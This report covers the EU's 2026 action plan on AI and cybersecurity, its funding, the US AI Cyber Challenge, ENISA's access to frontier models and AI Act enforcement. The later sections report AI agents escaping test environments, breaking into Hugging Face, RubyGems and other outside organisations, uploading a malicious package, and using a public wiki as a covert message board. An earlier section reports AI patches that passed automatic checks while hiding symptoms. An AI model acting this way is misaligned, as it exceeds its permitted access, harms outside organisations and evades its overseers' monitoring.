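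The idea for a European competition came from the Netherlands. On 19 March 2026, the Dutch Cyber Security Council urged ministers to support one, perhaps organised with experts in Germany and France, according to Security Delta's *Dutch Cyber Security Council (CSR) Calls for Investment in AI* (2026). By 12 May, a group of Dutch professors was collecting signatures for a public letter making the same request. Security Delta's *AIxCC Launches Call for Support* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers at European universities backed it. In the plan, the Commission cites the letter when it says that Europe's AI security tools are fragmented and not tested enough in practice.

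The professors had asked for a broader effort, in which teams would study how attackers could use AI as well as how to stop them. They cared most about building expertise, whereas the Commission mainly wants a working product. Such a product could be out of date within a year, but the people who built it could build its replacement.

### What an American contest found

The professors' group uses the abbreviation AIxCC, which is short for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing, plus credits for AI models, and could not touch its system once the final began. The final lasted about 143 hours, much longer than the four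 hours that CERT-EU gave.

The scoring favoured repair over discovery, with up to six points for a patch that removed a flaw without breaking the program and up to two for an input that proved the flaw existed. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

The seven teams patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A patch took 45 minutes on average. The teams also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The top three teams won 8.5 million dollars in total. DARPA arranged for all seven to release their systems as open-source software, so European teams can build on them.

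Reliability decided the contest. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. Its two closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Another team scored almost as well as the winner for finding flaws but got few points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues, many of whom work at Georgia Tech, conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

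Their most worrying result is that some patches only looked right. They gave two simple AI tools proof of each planted flaw and asked for a fix. One tool, Claude Code, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, if a malicious referral letter sent the hospitals' software into an endless loop, a tool might stop the program after a fixed number of steps, which would also cut off long but harmless letters.

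The tools used a model from February 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But reviewing the patches took two person-weeks, and the EU competition will also need experts to review patches, or it will reward systems just for passing tests.

The Commission's competition may also come too late. The American contest took two years, so a European one of the same length would end in late 2028. Companies are already developing repair tools. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by April 2026, according to CERT-EU. The Commission would probably get more from its competition if teams concentrated on testing and installing patches in places like hospitals and power grids. In the American contest, a team's work ended when it submitted its patch.

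### Key Actions 8 and 9: computing time and training

AI Factories are publicly supported centres that let universities, start-ups and small companies use supercomputers and datasets, often free or at a reduced price. In June 2026, the European Commission counted 19, plus 13 associated sites called antennas, which were gradually starting work. Under Key Action 8, the Commission and member states will "aim to" open these computers to people who want to test, train or run AI models for cybersecurity.

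This could help the grid operator that lost its restricted American model. The operator could run an open model at an AI Factory without buying the hardware, if it had arranged access beforehand. It would need a guarantee of quick access, because an operator under attack cannot wait for a university's climate simulation to finish. The Commission does not offer that guarantee or specify how much computing time it will set aside. The plan gives no date either, but the European Commission's *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026) gives "as of 2026".

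The Commission calls this "sovereign compute". The centres are publicly run and under European law, but the EU makes only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends on the United States and East Asia for AI chips. A foreign government could stop deliveries of new chips, but the installed ones would keep working. The operator would therefore have time to react, which it did not have when its model disappeared overnight.

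Key Action 9 uses the Cybersecurity Skills Academy, an EU scheme in which companies and universities pledge to provide courses. The Commission will work with them on modules about using AI for security, and ENISA will add AI skills to its standard descriptions of cybersecurity jobs. According to the factsheet, work on the modules only starts in the last quarter of 2026. A good first subject would be recognising incorrect patches that pass every test.

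### EUROPA and the planned laboratories

The most concrete European frontier project is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. On 19 June, a week after the United States blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which is separate from the competition in Key Action 7. The Grand Challenge opened in February, so it was not a response to the block. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes an open model for all 24 official EU languages. The competition was for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training.

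EUROPA wins up to 2.5 percent of the computing power of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, for one year, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. This is generous for a research project but probably far too little to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced systems, but a large model trained with too little computing power or poor data can be worse than a smaller one.

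France, Germany and the Commission are also planning a European Frontier AI Initiative. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes it as a non-profit laboratory that would begin with subjects such as AI agents and learning by trial and error. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that it was due to launch in late March. In July, the Commission was still working with the two governments to set it up.

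Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is also running a 125-million-euro competition to create at least three European frontier laboratories, according to Kooperation International's *European Sovereignty in AI*. The agency planned to support ten teams for 24 months from July 2026. It hopes they will find a successor to today's language models rather than copy them. This is a sensible bet for a small budget, but the outcome is too uncertain for hospitals to plan their security around.

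The Commission writes in the plan that frontier projects need so many resources that Europe has to work together on them. Europe currently divides its researchers and computing power among several projects, each with far fewer resources than a leading American company. Several small projects may be better at finding new methods, but training a very large model requires most of the money and computers in one place.

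### The proposed law and the equity fund

The Cloud and AI Development Act could bring some of these resources together. The Commission proposed it on 3 June as part of the Tech Sovereignty Package, along with a new law on chips, the Open Source Strategy and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. The act would prioritise frontier AI projects and allocate EU computing time to them, on top of what member states provide. It would also require governments to assess the risks of relying on foreign cloud and AI suppliers, and to choose European ones where necessary. Public-sector customers could help a European AI company as much as computing time does, because investors want to see sales. Parliament and the Council must approve the act before it applies.

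The Commission suggested a European equity fund in the same package to raise much larger sums. The fund would buy shares in technology companies, whereas most EU research programmes give grants. Shares suit frontier AI better than loans because a company that trains models for years before earning much cannot pay interest. The fund can sell its shares at a profit and invest again if the company succeeds, but it loses its money if the company fails.

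The Commission hopes that private investors will follow once a large public investor has taken part of the risk. Agence Europe reports that the fund might need an initial one-off injection of public money. Virkkunen said that the fund "can be a game changer", but in July the Commission was still consulting governments and the European Investment Bank about it and had not proposed a size. Frontier AI would also have to compete for the money with clean energy, biotechnology and possibly defence.

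### How much money there is

Much of the money in the Commission's announcements does not exist yet. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) says the largest figures in the June package are mostly targets for mobilising investment. The investment company EQT runs the 5 billion euro Scaleup Europe Fund, according to European Business Magazine's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Dream Is Becoming Reality. Success Is Another Matter*. The Commission expects the fund to make its first investment in 2026.

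| Status | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | €200 million by the end of 2027 | EU research programmes on AI for cybersecurity and on the security of AI |
| Committed | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing for a year | The EUROPA model |
| Committed by Germany | €125 million | SPRIND's competition for new laboratories |
| Planned | €100 million by the end of 2026 | Shares in defence technology companies, some of them in cybersecurity and AI |
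| Planned | €5 billion | Scaleup Europe Fund, for growing companies in strategic sectors |
| Proposed | €100 billion, as a target | Cloud, AI and gigafactories, which are much larger AI computing centres |
| Proposed | €200 billion by 2036, as a target | Data centres |
| Proposed | No amount | The European equity fund |
| Estimated need, without a source of funding | "Hundreds of billions" of euros | European frontier AI |

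The rows should not be added up, because some of the targets may overlap and several funds cover much more than AI.

The Record compares the plan's two smaller sums, 200 million and 100 million euros, with the roughly 125 billion dollars it expects Meta to spend on capital investment in 2026. Together the two sums come to about 342 million dollars, which Meta would spend in a day at that rate. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission does not expect these sums to pay for a frontier model and Meta's data centres also run its social networks. But these are the only sums the plan attaches to specific programmes.

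The "hundreds of billions" are hard to judge because the Commission gives neither a calculation nor a period. If the total were 300 billion euros spread over ten years, Europe's annual investment would be slightly more than a quarter of Meta's current yearly spending. Over three years, it would be almost as much as Meta's. Only the three-year pace would look like a serious attempt to catch up, and it would require private investors to provide enormous sums very quickly.

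### Would it cost more not to build?

The European Commission accepts that building European frontier AI would be very expensive, but argues that the cost of not building it "may be even larger" and will grow every year. Virkkunen went further at the launch, saying it "will be even higher". Neither estimated this cost.

Without its own models, Europe pays foreign companies for theirs and misses out on some of the jobs and tax revenue. It also risks losing access to those models. The block in June did little damage, but one in 2030 could do much more if American models are by then monitoring hospital networks, checking bank payments for fraud and writing most companies' software.

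A European model would reduce this risk only if it were good enough to replace foreign models and Europe had enough computers to run it for everyone. If Europe spent 300 billion euros on a model that most companies did not want to use, it would still depend on foreign ones.

The widening gap the Commission describes is a reason either to start immediately or not to start at all, depending on whether Europe can still catch up. If American models keep pulling ahead, the disadvantages of depending on them will grow, but catching up will also become harder. The plan contains no evidence on whether Europe can still do it.

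The case for European models is strongest in defence and intelligence. These services cannot send their secrets to an American company's servers, and they might need a model most when relations with Washington are at their worst. Some are already leaving American suppliers. The German Marshall Fund reports that France's domestic intelligence service is replacing the American data analysis company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company, and that its German counterpart has also changed suppliers. The Fund expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data and American ones for most commercial purposes, and considers full technological sovereignty "neither achievable nor a practical policy goal".

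A model for a few government services would probably cost far less than the Commission's estimate, because it would not have to be the best in the world or serve 450 million people.

### Infrastructure, open models and access

Some critics think the Commission should worry more about Europe's dependence on foreign infrastructure than on foreign AI models. Aura Salla, the EPP member who wanted Europe to favour its own companies, said in the July debate that Europe's dependency "is not primarily about AI models" but about "the infrastructure they rely on" (Euronews). European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70 percent. A European model that ran on an American cloud could become unavailable as suddenly as Fable 5 did.

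Salla's argument is a good reason to build computing centres first. Europe needs them whether it trains its own model or runs somebody else's. But computing centres alone would not have replaced Mythos in June, because Europe would still have needed a model to run on them.

Open models could be that replacement. The Commission recommends them for finding flaws and detecting attacks. Older techniques can also do more than the debate about Mythos suggests. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the American contest's 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Most of the flaws fuzzing missed were in Java programs, where AI was much more useful.

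Whether open models are enough depends on the attacker. A hospital mostly has to worry about criminals, many of whom will also use open models, so it can find many of the same flaws by running those models first. A defence ministry has to expect attacks by foreign intelligence services, which may have better models, so it cannot assume they will miss the flaws that open models miss.

*Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another, and that the French company Mistral does not compete at the frontier. If EUROPA's open model became as good at hacking as Mythos, the EU would have paid for a model that any criminal could download.

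The German Marshall Fund would put more effort into securing access to American models. Its proposed transatlantic working group would cost almost nothing compared with building a frontier model. Europe also has something to offer, because companies in Germany and the Netherlands are essential to making advanced chips, and the United States needs their governments' help to enforce its export controls. But an agreement would protect a hospital only while both governments respected it.

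Europe will have to negotiate for the next few years in any case, and open models running on European computers would make that easier. If a grid operator can keep most of its security work going during a block, the threat of another gives Washington less influence. Europe can get much of that protection before deciding whether to spend hundreds of billions on its own frontier model.

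## July 2026: how the plan was received

Members of the European Parliament debated the plan in Strasbourg on 7 July, right after Virkkunen presented it. Members from across the political spectrum largely supported it, according to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy and AI governance association IAPP. Parliament had no vote on adopting the plan because the Commission can issue a communication alone. The same session also covered heatwaves, wildfires and the car industry (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

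Members agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association for outdoor brands, reported broad agreement that Europe must depend less on foreign AI and cloud providers. They disagreed about whether the main obstacle was too much regulation or too little investment. Roccia noticed a similar split between those who wanted deregulation and those who wanted better enforcement of existing rules. Using public procurement to create demand for European technology had wide support.

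Salvatore De Meo, an Italian member of the centre-right EPP, called the plan "a strategic choice" for Europe's security, competitiveness and resilience. According to Eunews' *AI and cybersecurity* (2026), De Meo also cited an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV and said that AI must never replace human judgement. Aura Salla, from the same Finnish party as Virkkunen, was less enthusiastic. Salla pointed to Europe's dependence on foreign infrastructure and said that too few European companies worked at the frontier of AI. Bertuzzi reported that Bart Groothuis of the liberal group Renew warned businesses that hackers using the latest models "will try to put you out of business".

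Bertuzzi and Eunews quote nobody from the centre-left S&D, the Greens, The Left or the groups further right, so it is hard to tell how satisfied those groups were, beyond Roccia's general impression.

Their requests from May, which Agence Europe and Aziz-Rohlje had reported, offer another way to judge the plan:

| Request in May | Who made it | What the Commission offered in July |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated strategy | EPP, S&D, Renew, The Left | The action plan |
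| Faster implementation of NIS2 | Renew | An urgent appeal to member states, with no new deadline or penalty |
| Turning ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity | Groothuis | A role for ENISA in six key actions, with no promise of extra staff |
| Certified AI security tools | Groothuis | A testing platform, but no certificates |
| Access to Mythos as quickly as possible | Markéta Gregorová, Greens | Voluntary guidance by the end of 2026 |
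| Supervision of access to models capable of cyberattacks | Elena Kountoura, The Left | Enforcement of the AI Act, but also encouragement to use open models |
| A European language model | Renew | Support for existing projects such as EUROPA, but no key action |

The four groups got their strategy, but the plan only partly met most of their specific requests. Kountoura's request is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's advice on open models. Both hospitals and criminals can use such models to find flaws without anyone's permission.

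### Recommendations or new powers

Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. Some critics, whom Bertuzzi does not name, saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. Members of Parliament had already complained in May that the existing rules were inadequate. The United States had since shown how quickly a government with real powers could act, even if it used them clumsily.

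The wording of the key actions partly supports the critics. In two of them, the Commission promises only to "cooperate" or "aim to" do something, and the Blueprint is voluntary. The Commission calls the plan "an initial and targeted response".

The European Commission argues that Europe should first use the laws it has, and writes in the plan that the EU is entering the new period "equipped". Virkkunen told Parliament that NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act needed full implementation "now", according to Roccia. She also said that the AI Office would have enforcement powers in less than a month.

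The Commission has a good argument that a new law would have taken too long. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A similar law proposed in July 2026 would not have helped a hospital facing attacks that autumn. The EU can legislate faster, though. It agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But that law mainly simplified and postponed duties, and new duties for AI companies would probably have met more resistance.

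The argument is less convincing where existing laws contain no relevant duty, as with access to restricted models. It is also weak for the Cyber Resilience Act. Virkkunen wants the Act's main duties implemented urgently, but they start only in December 2027. Manufacturers could start complying before then, but they cannot yet be fined for waiting.

The Commission could also have put more pressure on governments without proposing any new law. It can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to write a directive into national law, and ask the court to impose a financial penalty. In the plan, it tells governments to implement NIS2 "as a matter of urgency" but does not threaten to take those that still have not done so to court by a particular date.

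The European Outdoor Group reported that, in the debate, Virkkunen asked Parliament to move quickly on the Digital Omnibus and on a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs ENISA's work. Her promise of no new legislation therefore meant that the plan came with no additional proposals. Some of what she wanted still depended on Parliament and the governments.

### Dependence on American models

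The press paid particular attention to Europe's dependence on the United States. Bertuzzi wrote that the plan exposed this dependence and that Brussels was "reduced to negotiating access". The Record observed that the EU, without a significant AI industry of its own, was turning to its regulations and market size to pursue its interests.

The Commission acknowledges that the most advanced capabilities are "mainly developed outside of the EU" and that foreign-led processes often determine who can use them. It also warns that adopting AI security tools must not create new strategic dependencies.

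The plan's own measures could make Europe more dependent on American AI models. If the Blueprint works, more European hospitals and power companies will use these models, and some will build their daily security work around them. They would be better protected while they had access but would have more to lose if it ended. The promised contingency measures, still undefined in July, are meant to limit that loss.

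O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American organisation, was more optimistic. He expected that, if the measures on evaluation, access and testing succeeded, they would reduce Europe's reliance on the United States and China for access to frontier models. This is doubtful, because the Blueprint is about access to the same foreign models, and users of the testing platform have to bring their own access. The European evaluator could reduce reliance on foreign testers, which is a separate problem from access to models.

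The public affairs company Vulcan Consulting noted in *Time to act against scary AI models* that the plan was not binding, but saw it as part of the direction the Commission had set in June, towards European capabilities at every stage from raw materials to AI applications. On this view, it matters less that the plan's nine key actions cannot end Europe's dependence, because they are a small part of a much larger programme, most of which still needs money and legislation.

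Others doubted that ending dependence was the right goal. A German Marshall Fund commentary called full sovereignty unachievable and compared the plan to the US executive order of 2 June. Both rely on voluntary arrangements for giving selected users access to powerful models. The commentary also proposed a working group, which could build on a commitment in the EU-US trade framework to pursue an agreement on recognising each other's cybersecurity rules. However, the United States could back up its voluntary scheme with export controls, while the Commission had no comparable way to make a provider give Europeans access.

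The British trade body techUK worried that the Commission's emphasis on sovereignty could sideline companies from outside the EU. Its *EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still found encouraging signs in the chapter on international cooperation, which mentions the evaluation network that Britain's AISI coordinates.

The plan can support either reading. The Commission wants to work with "like-minded partners", but it describes the competition for repair tools as bringing together European companies. It doesn't say whether a British company with an office in Dublin would count as European. techUK planned to take its members to Brussels in September to question officials.

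### A timetable without new duties

For companies, the plan's lack of legal force was an advantage. O'Grady stressed that it created no new compliance obligations. *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, from the law firm REVERA, described the plan as setting out how the Commission would apply five existing laws to advanced AI.

The plan also lists the responsible bodies and most of the dates in one document. Before July, a power company that wanted to know what the EU was doing about AI-powered attacks had to follow the AI Office, ENISA, its own government and several funding programmes. Virkkunen told Parliament that seven of the nine key actions would start in the autumn.

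However, most of these dates mark only the start of work. The competition, the open-source pilot and the work on training modules could all begin on time without any flaws being fixed. The clearest exceptions are the Blueprint and the testing platform, because the Commission promises to have defined the Blueprint and developed the platform by the dates given. It also promises to assess progress regularly and change the actions if necessary, but it gives no date for the first assessment.

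The claim that the plan adds no burden is legally correct, but following the Commission's advice would still cost money. A small water company might need to hire someone to install patches faster and review how it manages risks.

O'Grady was more concerned about duties that companies already had. The EU designed the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules before AI sped up the discovery of flaws. He feared that companies would struggle to investigate and report so many flaws within the deadlines, and that ENISA might struggle to process the reports. He thought updating the reporting platform could therefore be one of the plan's most important measures.

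The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The number of reports would rise sharply only if attackers exploited many more flaws, in which case the attacks would be a more urgent problem for the companies than the reporting.

O'Grady also wanted the open-source campaign to build on work that industry had already begun. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena and Project Lightwell, which involves IBM, Red Hat and Palo Alto Networks, are clearinghouses that coordinate work on flaws in open-source software from discovery to repair. Supporters of these efforts include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

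The Commission invites industry to sponsor open-source projects but mentions none of the three initiatives. If ENISA ignored them, the two volunteers who maintain the hospitals' file-reading library might receive the same report through two channels, each offering help. ENISA could avoid this by working with the initiatives, but the campaign would then rely partly on the American companies whose influence worries the Commission.

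### How much to centralise at ENISA

Sweden's government welcomed the plan and agreed that the EU should concentrate on implementation, but it opposed any arrangement that would mainly centralise access to advanced models at ENISA. That objection had received little attention in the parliamentary debate. The government set out its preliminary position on 31 August in Försvarsdepartementet's *Meddelande om handlingsplan för cybersäkerhet och artificiell intelligens* (2026), a defence ministry memo to the Swedish parliament.

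Sweden wants the Commission and ENISA to support and coordinate the testing of models while member states keep developing their own expertise. It also fears that new EU structures could take staff and money away from national cybersecurity work. Each country has a limited number of experts who can test frontier models, and working on EU projects leaves them less time to protect national networks.

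The plan does not require the centralisation that Sweden opposes. The Commission lists national authorities among the organisations that should get access under the Blueprint. However, ENISA would control who uses the testing platform, and Anthropic made its May offer to ENISA. If providers admit only one public body from the EU, access will be centralised whatever the Blueprint recommends. That might suit a small country without its own testing team, but Sweden would have to rely on ENISA to share what it learned.

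The Swedish government also wants any extra EU spending to come from other programmes within the current long-term budget, and says the plan should not prejudge negotiations on the next one. The Commission, by contrast, calls for a "paradigm shift in ambition and resources" on frontier AI. Sweden supports stronger European capabilities in principle, but under its conditions the EU would have to cut other programmes to pay for them.

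The positions of the other member states and the EU institutions were not yet known, according to the memo. The Council had sent the plan to national delegations on 9 July, and Sweden expected ministers to discuss it, for instance at a meeting on telecommunications.

### Companies and governments that said little

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have commented publicly on the plan as a whole, although it is largely about their models. Technology companies disputed whether the AI Act applies before a model's release. According to REVERA, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, directed its criticism at the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

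A few weeks earlier, at a lunch during the G7 summit in June, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an international coalition to set binding safety rules, including rules on structured access. The German Marshall Fund reports that the United States would lead the coalition. A company could support both the coalition and the Commission's Blueprint, but if their rules differed, it would have good reason to put Washington's first.

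The US government does not seem to have responded officially either. It had little need to, since nothing in the plan limited its power to reimpose export controls.

Civil society groups were also fairly quiet. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, published *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI*, which describes the measures and their links to existing law. Major security companies and associations of hospitals or water suppliers do not appear to have taken prominent positions, even though the associations' members would have to do much of the work of carrying out the plan.

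## August to December 2026: access to Mythos and enforcement of the AI Act

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, when ENISA was apparently still negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos 5. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September. By early December, according to press reports, the Commission was preparing formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models ENISA had received.

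### When ENISA got Mythos

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported in June that ENISA had gained access to Mythos. On 7 July, Euronews wrote that the agency's access was restricted. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5.

The September date is the only one for which the Commission has confirmed that ENISA was using the model. Techzine based its June headline on Bloomberg's report of an offer, and a source told Pisonero Hernández at the time that the two sides still had to agree on terms. The export controls then delayed access. Even after they ended on 30 June, Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

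ENISA could therefore hardly have been using Mythos 5 on 7 July. Euronews probably described the agreement in principle as access. ENISA might also have had the older Mythos Preview for a while, but the Commission's September statement doesn't suggest this. Luca Bertuzzi, who wrote both Euronews articles, also treated the September access as new.

| Model | First release | ENISA's access |
|---|---|---|
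| Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected organisations | Offered at the end of May, never confirmed |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected organisations | Confirmed on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September, to selected organisations | None as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Within about a week |

OpenAI had been sharing models with the EU since the spring, and no US order had taken its models offline, which helps explain why it looks much faster in this comparison. An insider told Techzine that Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU.

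It is unclear what led to the agreement. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA be given access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether such pressure helped. Its new powers could have helped only indirectly, because they do not cover access for ENISA's defensive work.

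### What ENISA may do with it

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, for example to look for flaws in the software that EU institutions run. The access does not extend to national authorities or hospitals, which would need their own approval from Anthropic. Techzine reports that NATO has also joined Project Glasswing.

Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of the model ENISA is testing. If the safeguards are on, ENISA would underestimate what a criminal could do with a stolen copy.

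ENISA got access to both models by agreement. The Commission, not ENISA, has the power to demand access to a model, under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web nevertheless credits Article 55 for ENISA's access and calls it one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was meant to create. ENISA also cannot make either company change anything, so if it found a serious problem, it would have to persuade the AI Office to act.

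The need for such tests was fairly obvious by then. On 9 September, the day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

### The AI Office's first requests

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The office also had few staff for anything more ambitious. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

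The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the requests were less simple than their title suggested. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the EU and found the office much more cooperative before August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

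Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes what the Commission wanted to know about security:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
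- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The second question is central to the action plan's first pillar. A European evaluator will be of little use if companies give outsiders only a few days with a model, and the Commission should learn from the answers how common such short access is.

A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

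The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The companies whose models are best at hacking may therefore have faced fewer formal questions in August than much smaller companies.

### Models that hacked outside organisations

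The action plan mostly addresses people who use AI to attack computer systems, but the AI Office's first major cases concern models that attacked systems their developers had not meant them to access.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

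The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On the same day, researchers published details of a May attack in which OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public repository of software written in Ruby.

The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident, although the AI Act required it to. The duty to report applied in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The case shows a basic weakness of incident reporting, since the authorities could easily have never learned of the incident if outside researchers had not investigated.

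A third OpenAI case raised the question of whether the company had reported an incident promptly. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received a report on the incident, but Regnier would not say when. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

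In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission had asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

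On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had announced no formal evaluation of a model, no order to reduce a risk and no fine.

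The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was also investigating. On 14 October it demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios. This should make it harder for the US government to dismiss the European questions as an attack on American companies.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act exempts testing before release, which gives the companies a serious legal defence. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes.

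An anonymous Commission official, however, said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the attack on it would meet that condition.

The comparison is a good argument about what the law should cover, but a less convincing reading of the Act, which focuses on companies placing products on the market. A company that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could help the Commission, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials rather than accidents.

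The Commission has a better argument based on providers' duties. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this view, the company would have breached its duties by assessing the risk poorly before the test, and the escape would be evidence of that. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the Commission might make this argument. The Commission would still have to show that the duty applied to the particular model, which would be easier if the company had already released that model or a closely related one.

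Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in the future. The cases also matter for other companies, because a ruling for the Commission would strengthen its claim that it can examine dangerous models before release.

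### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier AI and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss pacing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the idea.

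Slower AI progress could help the action plan more than most of its key actions. The plan tries to give defenders a head start, and slower progress would give hospitals more time to install patches before criminals get a stronger model. It would also give Europe more time to build its own models, which American officials might suspect was the real purpose.

However, the EU has little control over the pace. The most capable models come from the United States and China, as Virkkunen noted in October, and a meeting in Brussels cannot bind a company whose competitors stay away. Von der Leyen's call also fitted awkwardly with the Commission's position. Asked about Amodei's proposal that week, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. If that were fully true, it would be unclear why the companies also needed to slow down.

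The Commission later hoped that Washington would be more receptive to a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk's summary, the *Financial Times* reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for one after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen said this would take time.

### Virkkunen's claim that the rules suffice

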